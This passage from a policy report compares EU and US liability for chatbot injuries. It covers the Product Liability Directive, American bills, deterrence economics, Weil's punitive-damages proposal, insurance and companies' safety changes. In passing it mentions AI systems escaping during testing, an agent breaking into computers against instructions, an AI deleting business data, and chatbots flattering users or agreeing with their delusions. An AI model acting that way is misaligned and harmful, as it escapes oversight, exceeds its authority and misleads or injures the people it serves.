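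Article 15 prevents companies from limiting this liability by contract, so a $100 cap like Character.AI's would have no effect on these claims. The directive does not ban arbitration, but older EU consumer rules treat clauses that force consumers into it as potentially unfair. Those rules also generally prevent companies from making consumers sue in a distant court, as xAI wants to do with St. Clair.

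Bankruptcy can still prevent claimants from collecting compensation. When several companies are liable, the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them, which helps if only one is insolvent. Member states may set up a fund to compensate claimants when all the liable companies are insolvent, but they don't have to.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive compensates people, not businesses, and only for certain kinds of damage. It does not cover privacy violations, discrimination, or financial loss alone, known as pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses caused by their own AI agents, a practice the directive would not change.

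The directive would not help most of the defamation and copyright plaintiffs either. Wolf River Electric could not use it because it is a company, and Walters could not because he admitted he had suffered no loss. St. Clair could use it only if the images had caused medically recognized psychological harm. All of them would have to rely on other laws, as the German publishers did against Google in Munich. Someone like Hunt, who wants to prevent a future disaster, would have no claim because the directive compensates only for damage that has already happened.

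Older products remain under the 1985 rules, which could cause disputes about chatbots that change every few weeks. According to the recitals, a software update or an AI system's continued learning can modify a product so much that the law treats it as new. A person injured in 2027 by a chatbot launched in 2025 might therefore have to show that a later update changed it enough for the new rules to apply.

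A manufacturer is also not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service. This exception probably covers an AI system that escapes during internal testing and damages someone's computer. Free, open-source software is exempt too if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a paid app is liable for the app.

Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. An AI developer could hardly use this defense for a danger that researchers had already described, but it might work for a new kind of failure. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that nine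 national laws or drafts keep the defense and Finland's draft does not.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to pass their laws. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since completed its new product liability law, which parliament passed on October 8 and the government published on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had only a ministry's draft as of December 4. Sweden planned for its law to take effect on January 1, 2027, about three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

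If a country misses the deadline for putting an EU directive into national law, injured people generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until the country acts. Judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and an injured person can sometimes sue the government for the loss. But someone injured in Spain soon after the deadline might first have to argue about the old rules.

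### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 for claims that a company had been at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had led to the system's output. Because it would have worked with national law on damages, it could also have helped victims of discrimination and some people whose only loss was financial.

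The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also saw no prospect that the member states and the European Parliament would agree on a text.

On October 22, 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake." Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that also covers testing and development, which would close the gap for AI systems that cause harm before release. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that concern about such harm has grown after recent incidents with AI agents. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

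Kokalari has a point about the number of rules, but the AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines and does not give injured people a general right to compensation. A breach of its safety requirements could help a claimant prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive, but only for the kinds of damage that directive covers. Parts of the act are also not yet in force.

### The same injury in Ohio and Munich

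Suppose the chatbot that told Ana, in Ohio, to mix two cleaning products launches in Germany in January 2027. Two months later, Lena, in Munich, gets the same answer and suffers the same injury. The table compares their positions.

| Issue | Ana in Ohio | Lena in Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of court | Must show that each company has enough ties to Ohio | Can usually sue where the injury happened |
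| Whom to sue | The parent company is not liable just because it owns the others | Can sue the makers of the app and the model, and a parent that put its brand on the app |
| Is the chatbot a product? | Doubtful, because Ohio's statute defines products as tangible | Yes, though the developer may call the answer "information" |
| Section 230 | The developer can raise it, with a weak case if the chatbot wrote the advice itself | No equivalent for a chatbot's own answers |
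| Terms of service | May require arbitration and cap damages | The cap is void and forced arbitration is probably unenforceable |
| Company records | Broad discovery, if the suit survives a motion to dismiss | Narrower disclosure, once the claim is plausible |
| Proof | Must prove a defect or carelessness, and causation | May only have to show that a defect and causation are likely |

Lena has the easier case on almost every point. She would still have to show that she followed the chatbot's answer and that the gas damaged her lungs. The court could reduce her compensation if she carelessly ignored a warning on the bottles, and Ana would face a similar argument.

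But Ana might recover much more money if she wins. American juries can award large sums for pain and suffering, and her lawyer would probably work for a share of the award. German courts award less, and German lawyers can work for a share only in limited circumstances. The losing side in Germany also normally pays the winner's legal costs. If Lena has no insurance for legal expenses, she may decide that even a good claim is too risky.

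### American bills and state laws

No American law is as broad as the directive. None of the federal bills in the table below had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Status | Effect on an ordinary injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Would add a federal product liability claim |
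| Sunset Section 230 Act | Introduced in December 2025 | Would remove a defense |
| RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025 | Would block some claims |
| American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Probably little |
| White House recommendations | Published in March 2026; no legal force | Could block claims over crimes by users |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Adds a claim |
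| California AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Removes a defense |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Adds a claim |

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, comes closest to the EU's approach. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. It would also restrict contract terms that limit liability, require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits, and leave stronger state laws in place.

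A federal claim would avoid the problem OpenAI had in Walters's case, because federal courts can hear claims under federal statutes regardless of who owns the defendant. But it could also hurt plaintiffs who prefer state court, since adding the claim would normally let the company move the case to federal court. Supporters say developers will be more careful if they have to pay for the harm they cause. Opponents worry that the threat of lawsuits would slow American companies and be hardest on small ones.

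Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023 to remove Section 230's protection from claims involving generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a quick vote on the bill that December, and it expired with that Congress. The newer bill, from Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham, would repeal Section 230 altogether after two years, to push Congress to agree on a replacement. The narrower 2023 bill makes more sense for chatbot cases, because full repeal would also expose websites to suits over what their users write. Websites might respond by deleting lawful posts.

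California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Their operators must have a procedure for preventing messages that encourage suicide and must remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is more, plus legal fees. Oregon's SB 1546 creates a similar right to sue.

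The $1,000 matters little to a family whose child has died. The specific duties are more useful, because the family can point to a missing procedure instead of arguing about what a reasonable developer would have done. They would still have to prove that the violation caused the death, and neither law removes an arbitration clause from the terms of service. Critics say fixed sums encourage lawyers to bring large class actions over technical violations. Requiring an actual injury should prevent the weakest of those suits.

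California's AB 316 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. Even if the Florida State University case were in California, OpenAI could therefore still argue that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The ban may matter more for AI agents, which can take many steps that no person has approved.

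### Federal preemption

Preemption means that a valid federal law overrides state law. Garcia and the Raines sued under state law, so a broad federal statute could have ended their cases without a ruling on whether the developer was at fault.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the White House also asked Congress to act.

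In its recommendations of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override unduly burdensome state AI laws but keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive, because it applies to every business. But the White House also wants to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If "penalizing" includes awarding damages, this could end the suits over the shootings in Florida and Tumbler Ridge and the killing of Suzanne Adams. The Raines' suit would be safer, because no third party committed a crime against Adam. On child safety, the White House warned Congress against open-ended liability that could lead to excessive litigation.

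Representative Michael Baumgartner's American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act would suspend for five years state laws that regulate AI, except those that apply generally. SB 243, AB 316 and Oregon's law would be at risk because they single out AI.

The effect of a federal AI law on ordinary tort claims would depend heavily on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state boat safety laws and regulations did not block a suit over a woman's death from a boat propeller. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" did block a patient's suit over a medical device that federal regulators had approved. A federal AI law that overrode state "requirements" could therefore end many injury claims without mentioning lawsuits, unless Congress added a clear exception.

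Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect an AI developer from tort suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor, uses its system to serve a client, provided that the developer publishes details of how the system works and its known limits. An injured patient would usually have to sue the doctor instead, though the Act would not protect reckless developers. Lummis argues that professionals can judge whether to rely on a tool if they know its limits. That is reasonable when the doctor can check the system's answer, but less so when the system is used to find what doctors miss. Ana could still sue, because she used the chatbot herself.

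Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that one large state should not decide how developers build models for the whole country. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed a comparable law of its own, so overriding the states would leave people with less protection. The first argument is stronger against detailed rules on how to build a model than against negligence claims, which carmakers and drug companies already face in every state. Congress could set one national safety standard and still let injured people sue. A March 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn similarly combined limits on state AI laws with a federal right to sue developers.

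## Whether liability makes developers more careful

Supporters of the AI LEAD Act expect liability to make developers more careful. This effect, called deterrence, depends on how much developers expect to pay if their systems hurt someone. Procedural barriers lower that amount, but it also falls when injured people never sue or when a company is too poor to pay. Removing the barriers therefore might not be enough to change what developers do.

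### The developer's calculation

In the standard economic model, a company takes a precaution if it costs less than the expected liability it would avoid. Expected liability is the expected harm multiplied by the chance that victims sue, the chance that their suits get past the procedural barriers and the chance that they then win. The total is limited to what the company can pay with its assets.

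Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot that will cause $50 million of injuries on average. A better safety system would prevent all of them and would cost $20 million, so it is clearly worth having. The developer puts the three chances at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4:

$50 million × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = $3 million

If the developer considers only its legal liability, it won't spend $20 million to save $3 million. The table shows how that changes as more victims get paid.

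| Situation | Expected liability |
|---|---|
| As described | $3 million |
| No procedural barriers | $6 million |
| No barriers, and every victim sues | $20 million |
| No barriers, and every victim sues and wins | $50 million |

Removing the barriers doubles the developer's expected liability but leaves it at less than a third of the cost of the safety system. Even if every victim also sued, the developer would only break even on the system.

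These chances are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Yu and Hutson's count of federal opinions can't supply them, because it leaves out people who never sued. The chances also affect one another. A family that expects to lose a dispute over arbitration may never hire a lawyer, so removing the arbitration clause could lead more families to sue. But barriers also stop weak claims, so the share of plaintiffs who win might fall if more cases got through.

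Some people don't sue because their claims are too small. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) gives the example of a man whose airline won't refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would cost $500, but if an AI legal adviser charged $10, the claim would be worth bringing. Cheap AI advice could therefore lead to more suits, including suits against AI developers, though it would help less in a case that needs expert witnesses.

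Delay lowers expected liability further. A company that earns 10% a year on its money needs only about $2.25 million today to cover a $3 million payment due in three years. But a developer that is sued also has to pay lawyers, even if it wins, and may lose customers over the bad publicity.

### Multiplying the damages

If a company pays for only some of the harm it causes, courts could make up the difference by awarding more in the cases that succeed. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Under its formula, the total award equals the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay. In the example that chance is 0.06, so the award would be about 16.7 times the harm. The developer's expected liability would rise from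 $3 million to $50 million, and it would buy the safety system.

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that these damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Calandrillo (2010) argues that this ceiling makes no economic sense, and that courts should award punitive damages whenever an injurer might have escaped liability, even if its conduct was not outrageous.

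In the example, the right award would exceed the usual constitutional limit, because a multiplier of 16.7 means almost $16 in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation. Without the procedural barriers, the developer would have to pay 12% of the time, and the multiplier would drop to 8.3, or about $7 in punitive damages per dollar of compensation. Removing the barriers would therefore bring the right award within the limit, but would not by itself persuade the developer to act.

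A court that overestimated a developer's chance of escaping liability could also set damages too high. If it used a multiplier of 16.7 when the developer actually paid 12% of the time, expected liability would be $100 million, twice the harm. The developer might then spend $80 million to prevent $50 million of injuries, or withdraw a useful product. Polinsky and Shavell add that punitive damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers rather than the employees who were to blame.

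### Companies that cannot pay

Higher damages make no difference to a company that has already run out of money. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan therefore separate injurers who escape suit from injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning their assets are too limited to pay damages. Earlier writers had often treated the two as the same problem. Barriers such as arbitration clauses help a company escape suit.

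Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how limited assets affect care. A company that owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so it ignores the other $70,000 when deciding how much care to take. In his model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the resulting loss. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, a risk-neutral company with assets *A* smaller than *L* instead minimizes *x + p(x)A*. It therefore spends too little on care, and spends nothing if *A* is small enough.

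The gap between the harm a developer can cause and the damages it can pay is widest for catastrophes. Suppose a startup with $100 million has built a model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and $30 million of testing would halve that chance. The testing is worthwhile for society because it would reduce expected harm by $50 million. But the startup can lose only $100 million, so the testing would reduce its own expected loss by just $500,000, far less than the testing costs.

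Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule. A company that takes proper care owes nothing under that rule, so the testing would eliminate the startup's expected liability instead of halving it. With these numbers, a company would pay for the testing under a negligence rule if it had more than about $3 billion, but under strict liability only if it had more than $6 billion.

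That comparison assumes the court knows that a careful developer would have run the tests. Walters lost partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently from OpenAI. If plaintiffs can't prove that a precaution was necessary, a developer can skip it without being found negligent. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay for the resulting harm.

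Limited assets can also encourage companies to start dangerous projects. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An AI startup could similarly release a model that no amount of testing would make safe enough.

Whether the leading AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether they could pay about $20 billion, all or most of which it says insurers could feasibly cover. Google's parent company could pay that much, since it made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. Rijo reports that Character Technologies, which filed for Chapter 11 in October 2026, had $59.4 million in cash. Amir and colleagues note that small AI companies can serve thousands of users at low cost, so a single repeated error could cause far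 more harm than the company could pay for.

### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed changes to tort law to address this problem. In his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two weaknesses in current American law: plaintiffs must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances.

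Weil proposes strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he compares building the most advanced AI systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things must pay for the injuries they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions, because the activities remain unusually dangerous.

Strict liability is not enough to make a developer careful about a disaster that would bankrupt it. In the same essay, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would exceed the developer's assets and any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether one million or two million people died. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when deciding cases about smaller accidents. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial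 Intelligence* describes this as pulling the expected liability forward.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer could never pay for the disaster if it happened. If the same model is almost certain to cause a $10 million accident first, a court could award the victims of that accident $10 million in compensation, plus $100 million in punitive damages for the risk of the disaster. Knowing this before release, the developer would have a reason to reduce both risks.

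This only works if the two risks are related. Otherwise, a developer could prevent small accidents, which would remove the warning signs without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem, and his framework would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If a chatbot company lost customers' credit card numbers because an employee chose a weak password, for example, it would owe little or nothing in punitive damages. The case for them would be stronger if an AI agent broke into another company's computers against instructions, because better control of the agent could also prevent much worse incidents.

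Weil also wants compulsory liability insurance. In a February 2026 talk described by Harvard College (2026), he proposed that the required coverage increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

### Objections to the proposal

Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. In the example, if one expert put it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, punitive damages would be $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. Judges would also have to find the awards constitutional. The $100 million award is ten times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. It would be hard to reconcile that rule with punishment for a catastrophe that has harmed nobody. Legislators might have to create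 a separate civil penalty instead.

Proving causation would remain a problem even under strict liability. The Raines would still have to show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. Amir and colleagues warn that explaining what a model did and obtaining the necessary evidence can cost too much for an individual claim. Companies that cause such harms then pay too little, and Weil's punitive damages would never apply because nobody would win the first case.

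Lawsuits are also slow, and federal trials typically come almost three years after filing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so judges rarely establish the facts or set precedents for other companies to follow. But a developer that expects to pay in three years still has a reason to be more careful now, provided the payment is large enough and the company expects to survive until then.

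Strict liability could also discourage useful products. If a medical chatbot helped 10,000 people avoid serious illness and harmed ten, its developer would have to compensate the ten but would collect only subscription fees from the others. The developer might then withdraw a product that did far more good than harm. Amir and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI legal services, which could help people who can't afford a lawyer.

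Scholars also disagree about how much to rely on liability rather than regulation. In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments adopt meaningful rules for advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Liability also lets developers choose their own precautions, which is useful when they know more than regulators do. However, a regulator can stop a release before anyone is hurt, whether or not the developer could pay for the harm, which is a considerable advantage when a disaster would bankrupt any company.

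Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general tort law can already handle new technologies, while laws written for a particular technology soon become outdated and tend to favor the large companies that helped shape them. Ordinary tort law adapts well to familiar injuries, such as those caused by a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, but it has no comparable remedy for harm so large that nobody could pay for it, which is the case Weil is trying to address.

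### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance could make a developer pay in advance for harm that exceeds its assets, because the premium would reflect the whole expected loss. But a company with few assets has little reason to buy enough coverage. If the injurer in Shavell's example, who has $30,000 in assets, bought $100,000 of coverage, 70 percent of the premium would go toward losses the injurer would otherwise never have to cover.

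Governments can require insurance, as they do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions. If insurers can't, it can make companies less careful because the insurer pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurance requirement can also keep small companies out of a useful business.

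An insurer could easily check whether an AI developer's chatbot asks for users' ages or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It would be harder to tell whether the test covered the most serious dangers, or whether managers would listen to an employee who warned against a release. *Acting with AI* (2026) also warns of moral hazard and recommends tying liability to specific safeguards, such as verified limits on what an AI agent can do.

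American nuclear power offers a precedent for sharing liability across an industry. Operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor, and if an accident costs more than that, they all contribute to a shared fund. Together the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion, and federal law limits the operators' liability to that amount. A similar pool for AI companies would give each of them a reason to watch the others, but it might also come with a limit on what victims could recover.

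Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, from a business's general liability policy when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. Other insurers see a market for AI coverage, and *Acting with AI* notes that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB has introduced a liability product.

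Existing insurance policies may not cover chatbot injuries even without an AI exclusion. Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (2026), finds that standard business policies typically don't cover mental and emotional harm and exclude intentional and sexual misconduct. Evidence that a company knew its chatbot sent sexual messages to children would strengthen the case of a family like A.F.'s, but the insurer could cite the same evidence to refuse to pay.

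The effect of an insurance exclusion on safety depends on the company. Google would have to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it a strong reason to avoid them. A startup without coverage could go bankrupt instead of paying. In October 2025, press reports put OpenAI's insurance for AI risks at up to $300 million, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the Bartz settlement.

Unpredictable liability can also make insurance unaffordable or unavailable. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, vaccine and aircraft makers, day care providers and towns struggled to find affordable coverage in the 1980s because insurers couldn't predict what courts would award. The punitive damages Weil proposes would be especially hard to predict, so an insurance requirement might in effect ban any developer that insurers refused to cover.

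### How jurors divide the blame

The amount a developer expects to pay also depends on the share of blame jurors assign to it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 199 Americans recruited online. Each read two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted a business's data.

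The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company running it and the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks on both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI system in at least one case, for a total of 97 judgments. When they could no longer blame the AI, they often didn't shift its whole share of the blame to the company. In 71 of the 97 judgments (73%), they shifted some of it to the victim, the user or both.

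That figure overstates the shift, because some people just increased everyone's share in proportion. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted the judgments in which the victim or user received more than a proportional increase. They found 26 among the 95 judgments that allowed the comparison (27%).

One participant first assigned 40% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the company, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. In the second round, the participant assigned 30% to the company, 45% to the user, none to the AI and 25% to the victim. If the damages were $100,000, the victim could recover at most $75,000 under the second allocation. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the company would owe $30,000. It would have owed $55,000 if it had kept its original 40% and taken on the AI's 15%.

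Some states instead use joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any defendant at fault. The company would then owe the whole $75,000 if the user couldn't pay. This rule also matters when one company in a layered business is bankrupt. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence suits in 2006. So if a jury in Garcia's case had put 80% of the fault on Character Technologies and 20% on Google, Google might have owed only its 20% on a negligence claim.

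Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Critics of such rules worry that jurors will assign a rich company a small share of the blame just to make it pay. To test this, the researchers told some participants about a rule with a sharp cutoff, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least 50% at fault. These participants then divided the blame a third time. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only about rules without a cutoff. One person lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but all four together shifted outcomes toward the victim by about four percentage points.

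The experiment is a rough guide to real trials. Participants decided alone, without lawyers or witnesses, and could assign blame to the AI system, which a real verdict form would never list as a party. The experiment still suggests a limit to AB 316, California's ban on the autonomous-AI defense. Jurors may blame the AI even if the defendant doesn't, and the victim may receive less compensation as a result.

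### Evidence from aircraft, cars and vaccines

Other industries have faced product liability suits for decades, and scholars still disagree about whether the suits made products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) are skeptical that they do so for many widely sold products. Companies already lose customers if their products hurt people, and regulators set safety standards, so liability improves safety only if it makes companies take more care than they otherwise would. They cite studies of three industries in which litigation grew sharply.

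| Product | Growth in litigation | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Motor vehicles | Suits over injuries in crashes increased between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| DPT vaccine for children | Suits rose from about 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine did not become safer |

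They also found that more than a dollar goes to legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive. In their view, the benefits of product liability often don't justify that cost.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. A plane has to stay in the air to be useful, so manufacturers would work hard to prevent crashes even without lawsuits. Biology and federal rules limit how much a company can change a vaccine. More importantly, the studies examined a move from negligence to stricter liability, not what would happen if injured customers could not sue at all.

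Some research has found an effect. In a 1983 interview study, executives of large companies indicated that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, but gave them little guidance about what to change. The motor vehicle study itself included case studies in which liability seemed to speed up safety improvements.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell replied that their critics had cited no study showing that product liability reduced accidents. They added that they had never proposed abolishing it for all widely sold products.

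Their conclusion is discouraging for AI suits, but their reasoning fits chatbots less well than aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell planes built to it, and no comparable federal process exists for chatbots. Competition may not make chatbots safer either, because some users prefer a chatbot that flatters them or agrees with their delusions. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* also relies on market forces in arguing for a selective role for liability, so it has the same weakness when applied to chatbots.

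Polinsky and Shavell also accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures people who are not its customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because they can't punish the company by buying something else. Suzanne Adams and the victims in Tumbler Ridge were in that position, as are many people whom chatbots defame.

### Safety changes at Character.AI and OpenAI

Both Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products around the time families sued them. The table places those changes beside the suits and other pressures.

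| Date | Lawsuit or other pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Within a day, Character.AI announces stronger protections for minors and a reminder after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue on December 9; the Texas attorney general announces an investigation on December 12 | On December 12, Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
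| April 2025 | Users complain that ChatGPT has become too flattering | OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o |
| August 4, 2025 | No death suit against OpenAI yet | OpenAI announces reminders to take breaks |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | The same day, OpenAI describes plans for better safeguards |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from both companies on September 11; parents testify in the Senate on September 16 | OpenAI introduces parental controls on September 29 |
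| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 on October 13; senators propose banning AI companions for minors on October 28 | On October 29, Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 |

The timing suggests the suits had some influence, but doesn't prove that expected damages caused the changes. A company can't design and test a new safeguard in a day, so Character.AI must have been working on some of its October 2024 changes before Garcia sued. It may have announced them then because of the publicity. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update without any public lawsuit over it, which is better evidence of pressure from users than of the threat of liability. OpenAI's August 4 announcement came before the Raines' suit but after Judge Conway had let Garcia's case proceed, so OpenAI may have learned from its competitor's lawsuit.

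Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors is the most significant change in the table, because the company gave up part of its audience. Nothing public suggests that the damages it expected to pay had risen that month. Garcia's trial was still far off, and one of the Texas children's claims was still in arbitration. New legislation was a more immediate threat, and the company mentioned questions from regulators when it announced the decision.

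But the lawsuits had helped create that political pressure. Garcia, A.F. and Matthew Raine, who all testified at the September hearing, had become known through their suits. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that litigation, news coverage and regulation often reinforce one another, which makes it misleading to measure the effect of any one alone. A suit can therefore make a company more careful even if procedural barriers later prevent a ruling, as long as the suit becomes public first.

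It is also unclear how much safer the changes made users. Neither company has published figures showing whether fewer users were harmed afterward, and teenagers can avoid some restrictions by lying about their age. Researchers can't easily compare these companies with developers that faced no pressure, because the whole industry was following the same cases and bills. Internal messages about why managers approved each change would be much better evidence, but few have become public.
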